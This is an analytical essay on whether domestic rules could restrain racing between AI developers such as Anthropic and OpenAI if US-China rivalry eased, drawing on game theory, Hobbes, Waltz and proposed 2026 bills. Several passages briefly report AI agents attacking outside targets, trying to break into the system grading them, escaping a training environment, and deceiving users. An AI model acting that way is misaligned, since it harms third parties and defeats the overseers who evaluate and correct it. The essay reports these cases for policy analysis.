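# Whether domestic regulation could restrain racing between AI companies if rivalry between states eased

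## Company competition, state rivalry and the powers of a government over AI developers

A national government has legal authority over the companies on its territory. It can fine them, demand their records, or forbid them to sell a product until an official approves it. No authority has such power over governments. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the lack of an enforcer rather than disorder. This difference now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because a few companies are competing to build the most capable models while the United States and China compete for the power they expect those models to bring. Some people conclude that governments could control the companies well enough without the rivalry between states. Others expect that domestic financial, legal and political obstacles would still prevent binding rules.

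### The companies and what racing looks like

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In December 2026 the leading ones are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) behind them. All but SpaceX have their headquarters in California, which makes the state's legislature important to how AI is regulated. China's best-known developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A US Commerce Department analysis put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Europe has no frontier developer and wants access to the American models.

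Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, put Anthropic's revenue in November at a yearly rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Each company was worth around $1.2 trillion. Anthropic had committed to spending $895 billion on computing power and OpenAI $750 billion, in both cases more than ten times a year's revenue. With commitments that large coming due, either company would struggle to afford a slow year.

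Competition of this sort is ordinary business. Racing is the narrower practice of cutting safety work or shortening schedules for fear that a competitor will get ahead. That motive is hard to document from outside. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Dismissing such warnings is the kind of conduct racing involves, but the account doesn't establish whether the executives did so for fear of a rival.

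The evidence on motive is better for Anthropic. The journalist Jasmine Sun, quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), reports that some employees there asked whether the company should stop training stronger models even with no guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea and told staff that the company could pace itself without harming itself. The paper also quotes a former head of safeguards research at Anthropic, who remembered colleagues describing themselves as "constantly sprinting".

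Anthropic did later slow down a little, announcing in November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Amodei called this a very substantial delay, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from his group, the AI Futures Project, which models the delay as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

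Rivalry between companies can also push them towards caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies take an interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, but grants that the commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". Amodei runs Anthropic, however, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is currently winning and that a slowdown that holds everyone in place suits whoever is in front.

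### Customers and capital, security and power

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. A developer that falls behind loses revenue and talent, and perhaps its independence. States compete for security and power, and a government that falls behind fears a rival with better weapons and spies and a stronger economy. A losing company can still go to court or to a regulator, but there is no comparable authority to which a losing state can turn.

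Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) follows this division. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The obstacle there is legal, because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support. Democratic governments would separately seek agreement on limits with authoritarian ones, and the obstacle he names there is verifying that each side complies.

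The response to that essay gives some idea of how much goodwill can achieve. Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the proposal within a day, but their endorsements were not binding. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days before.

The two competitions overlap because the American state's position in AI consists largely of what a few private companies can do. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Any rule that slows an American developer is therefore also a foreign policy decision, even if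 the regulator does not intend it to be.

How much that should matter depends on what a lead is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead must be in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a marginally better model should count as decisive while factories, energy, engineers and alliances get little attention. If his doubts are justified, a few months' delay harms a state less than its officials fear.

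### What a government can do to a developer

A rule can apply to a model at three stages: training, when the company builds it; internal use, when the company's own staff and systems use it; and release, when outsiders get access. For most products only release would matter, but AI developers now use each model to help build the next (known as recursive self-improvement), so a company can gain from a model it never sells. A model can also cause harm before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked outside targets, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

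Voluntary commitments are the weakest tool. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before its wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order stops short of licensing and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. In September six companies (the five American developers and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text calling for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The first deadlines followed in December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, and *White House says AI labs will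 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds January dates for control standards and board reviews. Such a commitment can cover any stage the signatories choose, including training. But a company that keeps its word accepts constraints that a less scrupulous rival can ignore, and fear of such rivals drives racing.

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a power to stop the activity. Disclosure duties are the lightest kind, because they leave a company free to proceed once it has reported. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends these laws as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law can require disclosure at any stage, and Amodei wants a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a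 new frontier model or starts using one internally.

Liability makes a developer pay for harm, at whatever stage it arises, and so gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, because a developer that a large disaster would bankrupt has little more to fear from an even larger one.

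Mandatory testing obliges a company to let outsiders examine a model, and it can take place before internal use as well as before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills from late 2026 that would require it. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and require tests before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR Act in the Senate and the FRONTIER Act in the House would leave testing to independent verification organisations. Because a test produces only information, all three bills add a power to block a dangerous model.

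Licensing forbids an activity until a government body approves it. MONITOR would apply it to release, though a legislature could in principle require a licence for a training run too. Under a pause power, the activity is lawful until the government orders the company to stop training, using or releasing a model for a time. If officials are slow or undecided, the model stays off the market under a licensing rule but can be released under a pause power. Licensing also puts every developer under the same requirement, while a pause order against one company lets its competitors take its customers, so a pause reduces racing only if it covers all developers.

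SAFE and a report commissioned by California's governor both propose emergency powers of this kind. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment as well as releases, through a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts the process would provide that protection, arguing that the science of risk assessment is too immature to keep contested judgement calls out of the decisions.

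Some proposals would slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. SAFE would let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast capabilities grow. These limits would apply to companies' internal use of their models, which a release licence does not cover.

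In the United States, a further power, preemption, can undo the others by displacing state law with federal law. It can replace a patchwork of state rules with a stronger national one, or remove the state rules and put little in their place. A bipartisan House draft in June would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators paired preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace stronger state laws.

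### What it would mean for the rivalry to subside

People who say that domestic rules would be possible "if the rivalry with China subsided" can have quite different situations in mind.

One way rivalry between states could ease is through a diplomatic thaw that creates no enforceable limits. Something like this has already happened. During Trump's visit to China earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some sort of protocol on AI safety. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Yet within days Trump was rejecting calls for such cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline lets governments report accidents but doesn't limit how fast either side builds. An American regulator who proposes a licensing rule during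 a thaw will still face the objection that Chinese developers would use the time to catch up, and the thaw will not have changed whether that objection is sound.

A verified agreement, under which both governments accepted limits and could check each other's compliance, would change much more. It would greatly weaken the objection about catching up. It would also give the regulator more to do, because a government that has promised to limit training must bind its own companies to keep the promise, and must know enough about what happens inside them to prove its compliance to a suspicious foreign power. Voluntary commitments and release licences would not be enough for that.

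The remaining possibility is that one side falls too far behind to matter, which would give the leader's regulator time to slow its own companies without a treaty. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If every American developer stood still for six weeks and the Chinese kept their speed, an eight-month lead would shrink by a little under a fifth. Lifland's group estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which a lead of that size could also absorb. But Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which is far longer than any present lead.

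The gap may be wider in hardware. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. That lead depends on keeping chips out of Chinese hands, and in the first week of December members of Congress questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The lead also shrinks as a regulator uses it to slow companies, whereas a working agreement would not shrink with use. Still, a very long lead would test the companies most directly, because they would keep competing with each other and could no longer cite China as the reason.

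### The rules in force in December 2026

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, although in June it took two of Anthropic's models off the market for about three weeks. The binding American rules written for frontier developers are state laws, which mainly require disclosure. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks), but in 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay the bloc's AI rules. China comes closest to licensing. A company there must have a public generative AI service assessed and registered with the authorities before launch, a procedure known as filing.

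## The argument that governments can tame competition between companies but not between states

Every binding rule now in force, from California's disclosure duties to China's filing procedure, depends on a government's power to punish companies that break it. The argument for treating competition between companies differently from competition between states is much older than AI, and it starts from the fact that no government has this power over states.

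### From Hobbes to AI

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of a decade of civil war, Thomas Hobbes argued that people break agreements they would all gain from keeping out of fear as much as greed. Whoever keeps the bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His remedy was a sovereign, a person or assembly strong enough to punish people so that breaking an agreement leaves them worse off than keeping it. Once each person knows that the others will be punished for cheating, keeping one's word is no longer dangerous, even if people trust each other no more than before.

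Hobbes noticed that sovereigns have no such protection from each other, and he compared them to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory on this observation. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that under anarchy every state must see to its own security, whatever kind of government it has. Two states may refuse an agreement that would benefit both, because each must consider whether the other will gain more and how it would use the advantage. Waltz compared states to companies in a market, which also have to look after themselves, but he pointed out that governments limit how companies can do so. His examples included antitrust law, food and drug standards, and laws against shooting a competitor.

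*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although all would do better if none did. The paper argues that cooperation is hard because no third party enforces it, and concludes that legal institutions must do so. Karpf argues from the history of technology that new technologies develop in whatever direction is most profitable, and that regulation can change which direction that is. He also argues that a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes.

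*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers states that cannot agree to cooperate and that expect AGI (AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) to give its owner a decisive advantage. Racing then looks like one of the few ways these states can protect themselves. The paper mentions deterrence as another, but says it would be temporary and possibly unstable.

The argument depends only on the claim that a remedy already exists for racing between companies, while one for racing between states would have to be invented. Governments can ground aircraft and keep drugs off the market without airlines or drug makers having to trust their competitors. The argument does not require companies to be responsible or officials to be especially wise.

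### Two companies and a fine

Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of model, and each can be careful or race. The payoffs below are invented for this reference and stand for whatever the companies care about, such as profit or survival.

| | Company B is careful | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 9 |
| Company A races | A gets 9, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

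If B is careful, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by being careful. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 3, though each would have got 6 if both had been careful.

Now a government announces a fine for racing. A weighs the expected penalty, which is the chance that inspectors catch it multiplied by the size of the fine. Before the fine, A gains 3 by racing when B is careful and 1 when B races, so an expected penalty above 3 makes care the better choice in both cases. Both companies are then careful, and each gets 6 and pays no fine.

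If the expected penalty is only 2, a company that races alone still nets 7, more than the 6 it would get if both companies stayed careful. Racing against another racer nets only 1, less than the 2 it would get by staying careful. One company will therefore race while the other holds back, and the one that races does better. Poor detection also means that fines must be larger. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 30, more than three times what a lone racer earns. A company might well be unable to pay that, so a government with weak inspectors would also need the power to stop the activity.

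Researchers have built more detailed versions of this game. In *To regulate or not* (2019), taking precautions lowers a developer's payoff and slows it down. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5, in a race expected to last nine rounds. With two companies, the unsafe step yields a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. The penalty comes only at the end, when a company that has taken unsafe steps may lose everything it has won.

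Two governments facing the same payoffs as the two companies would also race, but nobody would fine them for it. The US government can change the payoffs for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese government can change them for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but neither government can fine the other for letting its developers race.

### Developers who ask for rules

Both companies in the example would favor the fine because it raises each one's payoff from 3 to 6. If real developers are in a similar position, we would expect some of them to ask governments for binding rules, and the two largest are already doing so.

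In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei explained that Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency because the risks were too unclear and a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. He now thought the risks had arrived, and cited the danger that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview posed to computer security. He proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's deployment.

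OpenAI made a similar request in September. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company wanted Congress to require independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked frontier developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared rules so that cautious companies do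 not fall behind, which is the reasoning of the two-company example. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore still lacks the enforcement that Hobbes thought agreements need.

Requests like these are weak evidence, and less telling than restraint that requires sacrifice, because a company gives up little by asking. It can ask for a law that it expects Congress never to pass, or for one that would burden its competitors more. Karpf notes that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

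### What one company's restraint achieves

OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to gain two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

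Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland's group expects the wait to have more effect if the company keeps it up while AI takes over its own development. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These figures do not quite prove that restraint by one company is futile. Stopping research completely might achieve more than delaying a training run, but it would also hurt the company far more. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, RogerDearnaley uses illustrative odds to explain why a worried developer might still carry on. The developer might put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if it moves quickly and 60 percent if it leaves the race to others. Stopping alone would then seem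 to make a good outcome less likely, even to a company that would like everybody to slow down.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to superintelligence to set a good example leads its competitors to copy the racing as well as the example. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A company that slows down alone has no assurance of keeping that advantage.

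### When a government would choose to act

In the two-company example the government levies its fine without hesitation. Real governments first have to decide whether they want a rule at all, and that is where rivalry with other states comes in. Let B be the safety benefit of a rule as the government sees it, R the cost of falling behind a rival state, and D the domestic political cost, such as lost donations or a long fight in the legislature. The government acts only if

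B > R + D

Like the payoffs, this condition is a simplification made for this report. Nobody can measure the three quantities, and a government is not a single decision-maker who adds them up. The condition is still useful because it distinguishes two situations that look alike from outside.

Suppose that in one country B is 5, R is 4 and D is 2. R and D add up to 6, which outweighs the benefit of 5, so the government does nothing. If the rivalry disappears and R falls to zero, the total drops to 2 and the government adopts the rule. In a second country, B and R are the same but D is 7. The total is 11 with the rivalry and 7 without it, so the government doesn't adopt the rule in either case. While the rivalry lasts, both governments decline to regulate and blame a foreign competitor. An observer could tell which government's explanation was true only after the rivalry eased.

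In the first country, any R below 3 would be enough, so R does not have to fall to zero. But an improvement in relations between states that lowered R from 4 to 3.5 would change nothing there.

How large R seems depends heavily on what officials believe about AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first state to build superintelligence could easily disarm all the others. On this view, AI would by then be doing the research that improves AI, so even a small lead would keep growing until nobody could catch up. To a government that believes this, R outweighs almost any B. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump expressing a similar view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses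 the term "regulation sacrifice" for the deregulation at home and half-hearted diplomacy abroad that follow from such beliefs.

Amodei puts R lower. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Amodei's November essay, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. If so, Washington could reduce R without waiting for diplomacy.

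R and D are also less separate than the condition implies. A company that dislikes a rule can tell legislators that it will benefit China, an argument that gets much of its force from the rivalry. If the rivalry eased, D might fall along with R, or the company might find another argument.

### Treaties that states keep and regulators that companies capture

The contrast between order at home and anarchy abroad exaggerates both. States keep many treaties that nobody can force them to keep. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained how such cooperation can last in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). When the same parties face each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can take the place of fines.

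With the payoffs from the two-company example, a state that races while its rival is careful gains 3 in that round. If the rival responds by racing from then on, the first state loses 3 in every later round. Being careful is therefore worthwhile as long as each state expects at least one more round on average. If the racing goes unnoticed for an extra round, that minimum rises to about 2.4 rounds.

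Quick detection thus partly substitutes for an enforcer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies a similar idea to agreements on AI. Either side can suddenly break out of a treaty that relies on verification, but once the other side detects the breach, it can abandon the treaty just as suddenly, which limits what the first side gains by cheating.

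This kind of enforcement is hard to apply to AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI companies, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a lag, because its public models trail its private ones. And if the dominance doctrine is right, nobody will be able to punish the winner after the first round.

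Arms control has a mixed record even for weapons that inspectors can count. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then ran a large secret bioweapons programme for about two decades.

The payoffs may still make agreement look harder than it is, because they leave out the risk that the winner of the race cannot enjoy the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In the example, this might happen if a state that races could lose control of its own system and, with it, everything it has gained. If the chance of this is one in three, the lone racer's 9 is worth only 6 on average and the 3 from mutual racing only 2, so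 racing no longer gains anything. If the chance is higher, each state does better by taking care, even without a fine.

This is more complicated if a disaster would strike both countries, whichever of them caused it. A state that held back while its rival raced would still face the danger, and would also give up its chance of winning. Unless a second racer added much to the danger, each state would want to be careful only if it could count on the other to do the same. They would then mostly need a way to check on each other.

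People who hold the dominance doctrine set this risk aside because they expect the builders of superintelligence to keep control of it, while those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine expect the builders to lose control. How badly states need an enforcer therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether the builders can control superintelligence.

At home, the government may be less independent of the companies than Hobbes imagined a sovereign would be. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them and turn it to their own benefit. When companies control their regulator's decisions, economists call this capture. A captured regulator could set the fine too low, or write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. It could also enforce the rules selectively, which in the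 example is enough for racing to continue. If only A has to fear the penalty, B races and gets 9 while A stays careful and gets 2.

A government can abuse the same power without any company's help. In his June proposal, Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism, since officials could use their power to block dangerous models against developers they dislike. A government may also hesitate to use its power at all if its military and intelligence agencies rely on a few private developers.

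### Power, legal right, political will and competence

The claim that a government could restrain its own companies depends on four premises, and less rivalry between states would not by itself make any of them true.

A government must have the power to make its penalties effective. The fine in the example fails if a company can escape it by moving abroad or has already published a model that nobody can recall. American officials seem to have a good deal of this power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a June 2026 order after which Anthropic withdrew two models within hours.

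The government must also have the legal right to use that power. Hobbes's sovereign answered to no court, but a modern developer can sue the government. If the developer's lawyers are confident of winning, the expected penalty is close to zero, however large the statutory fine.

Once R is gone, the condition B > R + D becomes B > D, and political will depends on whether a rule's benefit exceeds its domestic drawbacks. People who blame the lack of binding rules on China must think D is fairly small, while those who expect the obstacles to outlast the rivalry think it is large.

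Inspectors have to find violations for the fine to deter racing, and officials have to judge B well enough to know when a rule is worth having. Amodei, who wants the regulation, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Inspectors also have to tell racing from care. A company is deterred by the difference between the penalties it expects for racing and for being careful, so if inspectors punish careful developers as often as reckless ones, racing still dominates, however large the fine.

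## The view that rivalry with China is the main obstacle to binding rules

American politicians often cite China to explain why frontier developers face so few binding rules. Some argue that there should be no rule because it would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Others want rules and regret that this fear blocks them. Both camps treat R, the harm from falling behind a rival state, as the term that determines whether a government acts.

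### Politicians and companies who fear losing the lead

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a hearing in 2025 on "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulations. In September 2026 he told Politico, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." Nellis quotes the remark in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (2026) and answers that nobody should build such robots.

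The Trump administration has argued along the same lines since it took office. In January 2025 it withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In July the administration released its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

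*Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents similar arguments that companies made when the White House asked for advice on the plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

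The argument is compatible with some binding rules. Frazier (2025), a legal academic, told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* that a training run can last several months and that no developer could manage fifty of them, one for each state's requirements. Conflicting state laws could therefore delay models for the whole country while its adversaries kept developing theirs. He concluded that Congress should regulate the development of frontier models and the states should regulate how people use them.

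Technology companies were using this argument long before frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) finds the same warning in debates over privacy and antitrust law. There is reason to be suspicious when a company uses the same argument against every rule, but the argument may still be right in a particular case.

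After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, several Republican leaders cited China again in opposing one, but they also gave other reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump stressed the need to win and dismissed the warnings, saying that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

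Easing the rivalry would not answer any of these other objections. If Trump thinks the dangers are imaginary, he sees little benefit in a rule (a low B), whatever China does. Vance suspects capture, but he did not reject rules outright. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China.

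### Officials who regret the race

Democrats have generally worried about China too, but have argued that well-designed safeguards would help the United States lead. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats, and said that America, not China, must lead its development.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is more openly troubled by the conflict between those aims. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he describes a race to the bottom in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither will take the necessary safety measures. He rejects Cruz's distinction between American and Chinese killer robots. Sullivan doubts China is ready for an agreement on the pace of development, but believes the two countries need diplomacy to get through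 this period.

Beijing may doubt the motives behind American proposals for restraint. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the state newspaper Global Times thought Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused were both trying to contain China.

### Abiri's case against the Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the most detailed version of the complaint in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He describes a bet, which he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that makes this bet tries to win the race first and regulate afterwards.

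Abiri's American evidence consists largely of statements like those above. For China, he cites Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and the changes Beijing made to its generative AI rules before issuing them in July 2023. The final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its demand that output be accurate, but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that this evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

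The argument has a further difficulty in China's case. Abiri rebuts the claim that Chinese developers operate without constraint by noting that the mandatory assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot by about six months. Beijing may well have softened its rules for the sake of the race and still have ended up with stricter ones than Washington. In that case, fear of losing the race has not prevented binding rules in one of the two countries where that fear is strongest.

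Abiri mainly argues that the bet fails even as security policy because it depends on three false assumptions.

The bet assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that Abiri cites. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, published models and researchers who change jobs.

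Test scores can converge while the follower is still months behind, however, because once all good models do well on a test, their scores no longer show which is better. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. Since 2023 the average has been 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. The American lead has therefore lasted longer than Abiri's figures suggest. But it has not grown so large that nobody can close it, and a government that plans to win first and regulate afterwards needs a lead of that size.

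The second assumption is that oversight slows developers enough to matter. Abiri replies with examples from other industries. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox", a supervised setting for testing new products, that cut the time to market by 40 percent. The median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. His counterexample is the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

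These cases do not establish as much as he wants. The sandbox was faster than the regulator's ordinary procedure, and the reformed drug review was faster than the old one. Both show that good regulation is quicker than bad regulation, but frontier developers would be comparing good regulation with almost no regulation.

The remaining assumption, which Abiri examines over three periods, is that being first makes a country safer. In the near term he expects disinformation and cyberattacks, and argues that the main remedies, such as labels that record where a video came from, won't spread unless the law requires them. Over the next few years he fears that AI will help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, a country could lose control of its own system. In each case, racing creates a danger at home and gives rivals the same capability some months later.

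This is his strongest argument, because it applies even if the lead is real and rules are slow. Its weakness is that an American rule binds only American developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model that can help to design a pathogen, the United States can't use a licensing law to recall it. A country that regulates alone removes only the danger its own companies create, and how much that helps depends on how far behind the foreign models are.

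Abiri also considers the claim that democracies must build the most powerful systems first to give them good values. He replies that outsiders can steal, copy and modify a model, so whoever rushed to build one first would soon lose control of it. He answers the objection that safety researchers need access to the strongest models by saying that they already have it and still cannot fix models that deceive their users. He cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on containment rules for altered DNA and then continued their research.

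If Abiri is right, R is much smaller than officials think, and they could regulate now without any change in relations with China. A mistaken belief about the rivalry would be stopping them. He suspects that this belief persists partly because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories, and partly because people tend to see contests as more zero-sum than they are.

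### How many months ahead the United States is

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Sullivan put it at about six months in October. In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and estimated that the United States had roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

The main challenge to these figures came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already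 described the gap between the top models as almost closed.

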